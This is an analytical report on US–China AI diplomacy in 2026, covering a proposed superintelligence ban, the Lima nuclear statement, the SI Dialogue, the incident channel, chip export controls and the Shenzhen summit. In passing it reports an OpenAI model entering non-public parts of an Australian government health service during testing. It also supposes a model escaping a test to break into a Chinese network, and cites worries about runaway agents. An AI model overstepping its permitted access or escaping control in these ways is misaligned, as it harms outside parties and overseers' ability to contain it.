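**Lost benefits.** A ban would also delay any benefits stronger AI could bring, such as cures for diseases. Scher and colleagues accept this delay, along with losses for industry and financial markets. Their draft would keep current models available and allow exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Like Sloan, Continuations points to the slow uptake of existing models, which suggests that businesses would lose less from a pause than one might expect.

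The strength of this objection depends mostly on the size of the risk. A delay of some decades is a small sacrifice if superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the figure used in the draft. If the risk is negligible, the delay would lead to many deaths for no benefit. Semafor reported that AI accelerationists, who want faster development, had criticised even Plan A for taking the danger for granted.

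**Distrust.** Each government would give a rival access to its most valuable computers. Inspectors might steal trade or military secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would accept such an invasive deal either, since it is only about eight months behind and may expect to catch up. The plan's author replied that the country falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so a stronger China would make the United States more eager for one. That is true, but both countries have to want the deal at the same time.

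The draft is meant to reduce the need for trust. Both countries would receive all the inspection data and could check it with their own spies and satellites. Inspectors could not remove data from the sites where they approve training runs, and the most sensitive facilities could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. These restrictions would reduce the risk of espionage but not eliminate it. The more a military data centre limits access, the less the other side can learn about what it does.

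The governments could start with smaller steps. The American think tank IFP recommended in 2026 that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to their agreement. The two presidents would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, and their officials would later open secure communication channels and warn each other of large training runs. Only then would the governments negotiate the ban, which the protesters wanted straight away.

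## What Washington and Beijing had agreed on AI before November

When the protesters gathered outside OpenAI, the American and Chinese governments had already agreed to hold talks about AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Under Biden, they had also made a joint statement about nuclear weapons. If Trump and Xi only repeated these promises in Shenzhen, that wouldn't count as a result of the meeting. Carrying one out, or settling a detail the governments had left open, would be limited progress.

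### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. They issued no joint statement and started no joint project. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on AI chips, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

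Six months later, the White House announced that Biden and Xi, meeting at the APEC summit in Lima, had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, so that a person, not an AI system, would decide whether to launch. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

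The Lima statement is a political declaration, not a treaty. It gives neither country a way to inspect the other's command systems, and it does not limit what OpenAI or a Chinese lab may build. A military could comply while using AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, as long as a human made the final decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and has proposed more detailed rules on how militaries may use it there.

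The Geneva talks had no second round. Asia Society notes that the channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, and that the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for more than two years.

### The Beijing summit in May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Guo gave no date or agenda. The American government had issued no similar statement when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*.

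The American account came from television interviews. When Fox News asked Trump whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he replied that they had talked about it but that guardrails were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other", then added, "we want to have some guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". That goal is much more modest than a ban on superintelligence, because governments and large companies could still develop any model they wanted.

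Even this plan was controversial in Washington. Semafor found that some people saw value in talks but were wary of trusting China, while others thought talks could backfire, and that this split didn't follow party lines.

Chinese experts also had fairly modest hopes. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended starting with narrow issues where both countries clearly share a risk. For example, she suggested a way to communicate about AI incidents, since one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* includes her views and Sun's, along with Bessent's prediction that the talks could start within four to eight weeks. The talks started about four months after the summit.

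### The appeal for a slowdown

On 12 September, twelve days before Xi was due at the White House, Amodei published a letter calling on the United States and China to agree to a "speed limit" for AI development. He said they should at minimum agree not to use AI to develop biological weapons. Altman also called for a coordinated slowdown, and suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Forlini (2026) reported both appeals in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. The appeals followed a viral post in which a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade.

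Trump and Xi could have accepted Amodei's speed limit in full without agreeing to the ban that the protesters later demanded.

Both governments rejected the idea within two days. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The same day, Guo called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global AI governance.

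Many people in China also suspected that a slowdown was meant to preserve the American lead. Amodei did little to ease this suspicion, since he kept arguing that the United States shouldn't sell advanced chips to China. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, dismissed the letter as "self-serving editorializing" that came just as Chinese models were catching up. A co-author of Plan A had argued that the country falling behind has more reason to want a deal. The Chinese reaction to Amodei's letter gives that argument little support, at least when the proposal comes from an American company that also wants to restrict China's access to chips.

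Experts didn't expect a slowdown agreement either. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that any agreement was "a long way" off because the two countries hadn't settled basic questions such as which models to test and how, though he thought Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group expected the presidents to discuss a promise not to weaponise AI and principles for keeping it away from non-state attackers. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to rule out a surprise from the two leaders. The summit produced no slowdown agreement, and the results China listed afterwards included neither the promise nor the principles Chen had mentioned.

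### The talks in New York

Bessent took a softer position than Trump. Axios reported on 16 September that he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). Four days later he met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026, *Bessent*). He compared AI to other activities that cross borders and said the two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other.

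The Chinese side revealed less. The state news agency reported only that Bessent and He had discussed issues "relating to AI". The next day, Beijing still hadn't said whether it accepted the American proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that American export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda of the AI talks, according to Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026). Leaving out the controls probably made the talks easier, because chips had been one of the main disputes in Geneva. But the draft agreement and Plan A both depend on tracking chips, so officials who wanted to negotiate a verifiable ban would have to bring chips back into the talks.

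China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Some reports shortened this to the first formal AI talks between the two countries, but the Geneva talks came earlier. The New York talks were the first under Trump, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described them in advance. The White House National Security Council and the State Department had led the Geneva talks for the United States, and the foreign ministry had led them for China. In New York, AI came up in a round of trade talks led by a finance minister and a vice premier responsible for the economy.

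### Xi and Trump at the White House

The two presidents met in Washington on 24 September. In his opening remarks, Xi said they had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had written earlier on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as Trump standing by his long-standing opposition to guardrails. That interpretation fits his posts from the week before much better than a literal reading, which could suggest a pause.

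China's foreign ministry also described the private conversation, saying that Xi told Trump the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI, and that Trump said they should keep talking about the technology. Stan (2026), in *Xi leaves Washington with trade truce extended to January*, reported this account and noted that, as in May, the two sides signed no AI agreement.

Xi's phrase "always under human control" sounds closer to the protesters' position than anything Trump said, but there is no sign that he meant to rule out building a superintelligence. In the same sentence he spoke of developing AI for good, and his foreign ministry had dismissed the calls for a slowdown ten days earlier. Someone who believes, as Scher and colleagues do, that nobody can control a superintelligence could argue that Xi's phrase means not building one. But a government can promise human control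 and still believe that its engineers will find a way to control increasingly powerful systems.

### What the two governments announced

The White House published its results from the state visit late on 25 September, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). China published a list of eight results the next day, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI was seventh on the list.

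The table compares the two accounts. The American wording comes from a news agency story published in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

| | White House account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
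| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two governments' accounts match on the existence and purpose of both the talks and the channel. Because each government wrote its own account, this is fairly strong evidence that they had agreed on these points.

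Both governments tasked the SI Dialogue with exchanging views, which officials could do for years without negotiating any limits. They called the November session the "next" exchange, so they apparently counted the New York meeting as the first.

The date was the only firm commitment, and the two texts differ slightly on it. A session in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. The Korea Times took the "next exchange" to mean the expected meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, but the words could equally refer to a separate session between officials. By 11 November, Bessent was saying that the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither text names the officials who would take part or specifies how often they would meet after November.

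In the same announcements, the two governments gave specific figures for trade but no comparable figures for AI. They specified more favourable tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the White House said China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, soon wrote on X that the United States was committed to talking, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes both remarks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would put foreign inspectors in American data centres and let a council order AI hardware removed, is probably the sort of thing Kratsios had in mind, though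 a treaty between two countries isn't necessarily global governance.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone." Berkowitz also points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

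Bessent's original proposal was slightly more specific, because it covered incidents that could affect national security. The published agreement has no such threshold. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's network, the agreement could be read as requiring the United States to report this at once, only if the attack damaged something important, or not at all if its officials thought they could contain the problem quietly. The agreement also doesn't mention near misses inside a lab. The other country would learn the most from these about how dangerous the technology was becoming, but a government would be most reluctant to share them with a rival.

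The governments hadn't publicly filled these gaps by 17 November, two days before the Shenzhen meeting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that they had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A definition of "incident" or a duty to report one would therefore have been a new result in Shenzhen, but an announcement that the channel existed would not.

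The channel is also separate from the two armed forces' agreement to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". China listed that agreement after the eight main results and did not connect it to AI. An accident involving an AI-controlled weapon might fall under the channel or the memorandum.

On 25 September, Trump said that Xi had accepted "super intelligence" as his new name for AI (Webindia123, *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI*, 2026). The White House repeated this claim in its fact sheet. The Chinese government neither confirmed nor denied it in its list of results, which used "AI" throughout.

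Official Chinese usage didn't change afterwards either. On 29 September, Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) carried a spokesperson's statement about a dialogue "on AI". Two days later, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary from the state outlet China Economic Net, praised the new dialogue and used the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence throughout. The only evidence that Xi accepted the American term comes from the American side, and he may have agreed politely in conversation or agreed only that the Americans could use it.

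Judging by the Chinese text, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is about AI in general, not specifically about machines smarter than humans.

### Did the summit reduce the risk?

In the following days, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough, but thought the summit was important because it created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Chen had been more enthusiastic after the earlier New York talks, when a notification mechanism was still only an American proposal. He told Sedensky that it "sets a precedent that other countries may follow".

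Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, was more doubtful. She said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also thought substantial cooperation unlikely soon, but said modest steps could lead to closer ties later. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is.

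The analysts disagreed partly because they had different risks in mind. A working incident channel could help with the danger Xiao described, in which one country mistakes a malfunction for an attack. Experts interviewed for Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) also saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management. But an alert would come after something had gone wrong, and it wouldn't slow the development of more powerful models. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, there might be nobody left alive to respond to it.

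The events of 2024 give grounds for both optimism and pessimism. Talks in May produced no visible result, but the nuclear statement followed in November. The talks then stopped for two years. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, examined older arrangements between the two countries, such as their militaries' consultations on safety at sea, and concluded that such dialogues can last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both governments see some value in taking part.

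By that standard, the SI Dialogue had a mixed start. Both governments seemed to want it, and the Chinese commentary of 1 October described it as a standing platform. But the governments had scheduled only one further exchange, and its scope, "risks and benefits", was very broad.

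## Whether AI was on the agenda in Shenzhen

Neither government appears to have published an agenda for the meeting on 19 November. But officials from both countries talked about the meeting in the preceding days, and their remarks make it likely that the Americans planned to discuss AI risk. No official proposed, in the reported remarks, to discuss a limit on AI development, let alone a ban on superintelligence.

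A government might put AI on an agenda to expand trade in the technology or to exchange warnings about accidents, for example. Only a proposal to restrict what companies may build would have brought the two presidents close to the protesters' demand.

Trump and Xi's statements after the meeting can't show what they had planned to discuss, since either of them could have raised a subject on the spot. The lists of topics that officials gave beforehand are also imperfect evidence. American officials said Trump didn't intend to discuss the war in Ukraine at a three-way meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin due the same day, but *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump had said he wanted to discuss the war.

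### What American officials said beforehand

The best evidence that AI was on the agenda is a speech Bessent gave in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the SI Dialogue, which he described as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment "firmly in command". Bessent was reading prepared remarks and had led the American side in the September talks, so he probably knew what his government intended.

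Testing could in principle limit development if governments agreed to stop work on models that failed, but Bessent spoke only of exchanging best practices. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a dialogue "without a commitment to slow AI development".

But three days after the speech, senior American officials told reporters that the two presidents planned to focus on carrying out parts of their trade agreement, according to ABC News' *Trump to meet with Putin and Xi in China next week* (2026). Frank (2026), in *Trump Heads to Asia for Historic Meeting With Xi and Putin*, adds that Trump meant to complain about China's shipments of rare earths, metals used in electronics and cars. AI isn't among the subjects Frank lists for the two presidents. Newsweek produced that story with an AI assistant, which is a reason for some caution, but its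 description of the trade agenda agrees with ABC's.

Bessent and the officials may both have been right. The presidents could have concentrated on trade while Bessent and his Chinese counterparts dealt with AI in Shenzhen, or the presidents could have discussed AI briefly as one of several September agreements to carry out. Bessent's phrase "the meeting in Shenzhen" could refer to either.

The officials were much more open about nuclear weapons. They told reporters that denuclearisation would be the focus of the three-way meeting with Putin, and that they expected no concrete agreement. The White House was therefore willing to announce talks with Xi on limiting a dangerous technology even when it expected no immediate agreement. It made no such announcement about superintelligence. If Trump had planned to discuss a ban, officials would have had little reason to hide it.

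### What Chinese officials said beforehand

On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She told the reporter to ask the Chinese department in charge, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Mao did mention AI when discussing APEC, saying she hoped for "more practical results" at the summit in areas such as trade, the digital economy and AI, according to a transcript from China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 13, 2026*. She was talking about growth and a meeting of all the APEC economies. On 16 November, she previewed the meeting with Putin as an exchange on world peace and strategic stability, according to the ministry's transcript for that day.

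On the same day, a reporter asked whether a new agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries would affect the Trump–Xi meeting. Mao replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it. About the meeting itself, China News Service quotes her as saying only that the two sides were in communication.

Xi spoke about AI on 18 November, a few hours before Trump landed. He urged the Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI and the digital economy, and he celebrated the large number of new "unicorn companies and large AI models", Stan reported. He was addressing a summit of business executives, so the speech is weak evidence of what he wanted to tell Trump in private.

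The table sorts these remarks, as the ministry and the press reported them.

| Date | Speaker | AI as a topic | AI risk | A limit on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Bessent | Yes, through the SI Dialogue | Yes | No |
| 13 November | Senior American officials | Not among the topics reported for Trump and Xi | No | No |
| 13 November | Mao | Yes, but for APEC | No | No |
| 16 November | Mao | Only in reply to a question | "Governance" in general | No |
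| 18 November | Xi | Yes, but for APEC economies | No | No |

The evidence that AI risk was on the agenda thus comes mostly from Bessent. Mao's silence on AI risk does little to weaken it, because her answer about the Trump–Xi meeting didn't confirm any other subject either.

Press previews gave AI more prominence than the officials did. The Associated Press reported that questions about how to handle AI loomed over the meeting, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) put "tensions over AI" in its headline. Those tensions were largely about advanced American chips reaching China. The journalists were describing the circumstances of the meeting, which AI could dominate even if neither president intended to raise it.

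Elon Musk's presence on the trip is similarly weak evidence. He joined Trump for parts of the visit, and he owns one of the companies the protesters marched on in March. Officials gave no specific reason why he was there but pointed to his business interests in China.

### The November session of the SI Dialogue

Bessent had planned AI talks in Shenzhen well before his November speech. On 21 September, the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily reported that he had said senior officials from the two countries would meet there in November to discuss the dangers of AI and a channel for incidents. The officials hoped to reach a common view on risks including runaway AI agents.

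On 2 October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?). A person connected with the Chinese negotiators told the account that the two countries had very little time in September, so they planned to take up specific problems in November.

One of those problems was the meaning of "major risk". Yuyuan Tantian suggested that the governments agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. It then wanted them to settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if it doesn't. It also wanted more countries to take part in AI governance. A summary above the article presents these as the dialogue's three core topics, but the article itself calls them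 realistic directions, so they are the account's suggestions and not an agreed programme.

These proposals went beyond anything the governments had announced. A duty to report, with consequences for failing to do so, would be much stronger than a hotline that either side could choose not to use. A ban would also require an agreed definition of losing control of a model. But a government could accept all of these proposals without restricting what its companies build.

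The same article quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought federal cooperation with China might be slow and California could go first to build trust. California's rules matter because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. But the state couldn't make the treaty the protesters demanded, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties.

On 24 November, after the summit, Gilad Abiri argued in a Caixin opinion piece that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing an AI system. This would bring the talks closer to regulating companies, but a rule about releases wouldn't necessarily stop a developer from building a superintelligence and keeping it in-house.

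Two days before the Trump–Xi meeting, the governments still hadn't announced a separate date for the session, according to EconoTimes. There appears to be no public record that the SI Dialogue met in November.

### The American chip restrictions of 16 November

Three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on advanced AI chips. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes two main parts. Companies would need a licence to export such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, and data centre operators would need one to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients.

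The second part closes a gap in the older rules. The United States has blocked exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese developer can still rent thousands of them in a Malaysian data centre, send its data there over the internet and download the finished model. The Commerce Department said it wanted to make sure nobody could get around the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements".

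China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" the next day.

The restrictions resemble part of a treaty on superintelligence because they would require governments to find out who is using large clusters and for what. The draft by Scher and colleagues depends on the same information. But the Commerce Department's rule targets one group of customers and sets no limit on how advanced AI may become. An American company could rent the same Malaysian chips to train a far more powerful model. The rule would also give China no information about American projects in return.

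U.S. officials told reporters that they didn't expect to negotiate export-control policy on the Shenzhen trip, Frank reported. Greer had said the same about the September AI talks. The U.S. therefore didn't expect to negotiate over chips at either meeting, though a verifiable ban would have to cover them.

The American cabinet also disagreed about enforcement. Bessent publicly criticised the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company, although the Treasury and several other departments had supported it for months. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The dispute became a scandal when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. American intelligence officials reportedly believe she worked for China, which Beijing denies. The Justice Department had reached no conclusion.

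Trump didn't plan to raise the matter with Xi. Ker Gibbs, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, thought it would be "in the room" anyway. It at least made chip concessions look worse at home, because they would have seemed to reward the smuggling Bessent was complaining about.

### What China wanted

China's public position was that AI should be open to everyone. Mao's phrase about the common wealth of humanity was both a statement of principle and a complaint about American chip policy and the nine-country supply-chain agreement. Xi's call for closer coordination among APEC economies and Yuyuan Tantian's wish to include more countries in AI governance are consistent with China's position on openness.

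Even the choice of forum is difficult. Beijing would like AI governance to involve many countries, and can expect support from those that also resent American restrictions. Kratsios had said in September that talks with China must not drift towards "global governance". A treaty between the two countries alone would not have been an easy compromise either, because the protesters would still have been asking China to stop while it was promoting AI as a source of growth for the whole region.

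China had its own export controls to bargain with. Since April 2025 it has required licences for exports of several rare earths, and the resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe. The two countries suspended some of their controls in a trade truce later that year. Each side was already withholding something the other wanted, which made rare earths for chips a more obvious exchange than a joint halt to superintelligence.

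Beijing may have wanted American chips less than it used to. Bessent said after the trip that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. As an American official, he has an interest in saying so, but if he was right about the orders, offering H200s wouldn't have secured much Chinese cooperation on AI.

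### The other subjects

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted about an hour. If interpreters repeated each remark in the other language, Trump and Xi each had roughly 15 minutes to speak. An equal split among the trade truce, rare earths, farm purchases, Iran and AI would have given each president about three minutes per subject.

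Trade was the most urgent topic because the truce was due to expire on 10 January. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Ganglani that the conditions for extending it were "the number one issue". He thought the leaders might negotiate right up to the deadline. They did not have to finish in Shenzhen, because another meeting was planned for December at the G20 summit in Miami.

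Farm purchases mattered to Trump because his party had just lost seats in the midterm elections, including in farming states. He said in his opening remarks that he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers. Officials had already begun work on this through the Board of Trade, which the two countries set up to agree on mutual tariff cuts. The board held its first meeting by video on 13 November and was about to convene a working group on agriculture.

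Chen, who was in Shenzhen for the business summit, thought farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls. He suggested that both sides might prefer "something relatively easy" to show results and build trust. That is a plausible reason for leaving AI until later, because a soybean sale is simpler to announce than a definition of a dangerous model.

Iran was more urgent than either, because the United States was fighting a war there. Trump wanted to discuss the war with Xi and Putin, whose governments are close to Tehran, but American officials expected no breakthrough. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi had his own list of topics, which included cooperation against drug trafficking and the return of illegal immigrants.

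Presidents rarely draft treaties themselves and can quickly approve what their officials have spent months preparing, so an hour with a full agenda doesn't by itself rule out a large agreement. The lack of any visible preparation for a ban was a more serious obstacle.

### The prospects for talks and for a treaty

Most of these facts made further AI talks likely. Both governments had promised a November exchange, so cancelling it would have been embarrassing. Bessent had publicly described its subjects and was travelling to Shenzhen. The two presidents also had a truce to extend and another summit in a month, so neither had much reason to quarrel over a conversation about risk that required little of either side.

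Recent accidents helped the case for an incident channel. OpenAI disclosed that in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. When Xiao suggested a channel, she had in mind accidents such as a similar intrusion into a Chinese network. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thought the two countries might start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder this.

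The chip restrictions had a more mixed effect. They gave Beijing a grievance to raise in any talks on AI, and perhaps a reason to attend. But they also strengthened the Chinese suspicion, already evident in the reaction to Amodei's letter, that Americans who speak of AI risk mainly want to stay ahead. A ban would have required China to trust that the limits applied to both countries, but Washington had announced restrictions on China alone three days before the meeting.

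The comparison with nuclear weapons is discouraging. Trump wanted a new arms agreement that would include China, but Beijing had shown little interest. China has somewhat more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, so a freeze would leave China permanently behind. It could object to a cap on computing power for the same reason. A ban on superintelligence is a slightly better offer, because neither country has one yet and both would be giving up the same thing. But that argument is weakened by the fact that the United States has most of the best chips and could therefore break the agreement faster.

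American politics also made a treaty harder. Two thirds of the Senate would have to consent to it, and a verifiable treaty would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Few senators would have wanted to defend that in the week after Huang's resignation. Xi and Trump could have postponed the Senate vote by agreeing only to open negotiations, which needs no vote, but both governments would have had to reverse what they had said in September about a slowdown.

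## What Trump and Xi said and agreed about AI in Shenzhen

Both governments confirm that Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their accounts have little else in common. The Chinese readout contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination on safety and for human control. The American account comes from television interviews, in which Trump described a shared wish for "minimum guardrails" and Bessent described an agreement about military AI. The two governments don't appear to have issued a joint text on AI.

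### Trump's speech to the APEC leaders

Trump addressed the APEC leaders' plenary session before his meeting with Xi. He told the leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that they had to manage carefully. He then said he opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

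Reports differ on an important word, whether Trump said "robust regulation" or "globalist regulation". Bloomberg's story in Business Standard has "robust", as does IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on notes from the White House press pool. AFP heard "globalist", according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety rules* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı, the Turkish state news agency, also used "globalist" in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*. Counting outlets doesn't settle the question, since Bloomberg may have used the same pool notes as IANS. "Globalist" would at least match the language of Kratsios, who had rejected a "globalist scheme of control" in September.

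If Trump said "globalist", he was objecting to international rules and could still have accepted strict American ones. If he said "robust", he was objecting to strict rules anywhere but could still have accepted a weak agreement with Xi. In both versions he opposed anything that would control and stifle the technology, so he was unlikely to have accepted a ban.

Trump and Xi differed on regulation, but both wanted more AI and said it carried risks. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented them as opposites, but Xi wasn't asking anyone to slow down. He told the APEC gathering that AI and the digital economy were "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged members to use AI to upgrade their industries, IANS reported.

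### The Chinese readout

Xinhua published the Chinese readout at 18:51 that evening. The sentence on AI comes between passages on cooperation against crime and the dispute over Taiwan. Xi says there that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control".

This is Xi's opinion about what ought to happen. The readout describes only one thing as agreed by both sides, an "action plan" for what it calls a constructive relationship of strategic stability. The readout includes remarks by Trump on Taiwan and relations in general, but none on AI. Governments usually choose their verbs carefully in such texts, so Beijing probably didn't want to present the sentence on AI as a joint commitment.

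The action plan could eventually include AI, but the readout does not link them. The two governments had already unveiled the plan's underlying framework in May, and China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable for the plan, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

Xi's wording was mostly familiar too. He had used the phrase about human control at the White House in September, when the Chinese account of his talks with Trump referred to preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). In November the concern was "safety risks", which sounds broader because it could include systems that malfunction or escape their operators, as well as people who want to do harm.

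But the change may only come from translation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and News Made Clear's summary of the Chinese embassy's version uses "AI security risks" instead, which could simply refer to hackers using capable models.

The Chinese embassy in Washington was almost certainly repeating the Xinhua readout, though some readers may have taken its version for a second Chinese statement. Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (2026), a Dutch news agency story, quotes the embassy as calling for coordination, the prevention of AI risks and lasting human control. Xinhua's text makes the same points in the same order, and the embassy had posted an account of the presidents' meeting.

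The readout mentions neither the SI Dialogue nor the incident channel, so it doesn't settle any of the questions left open in September, such as which incidents the two countries must report.

### "Minimum guardrails"

*Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin* (Ordoñez, 2026) reports that Trump didn't formally take questions in China, although presidents normally do so at the end of a foreign trip. He held his press conference in Washington the next day, so his first descriptions of what he and Xi had said about AI came from interviews with American broadcasters.

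On 19 November Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed SI and were both strongly interested in it. He said they thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant. These remarks come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo is a news aggregator that converts dollar amounts into yen, and its version of Trump's APEC speech differs from Bloomberg's. Its quotations have probably been translated into Japanese and back, so Trump's exact words may have been slightly different.

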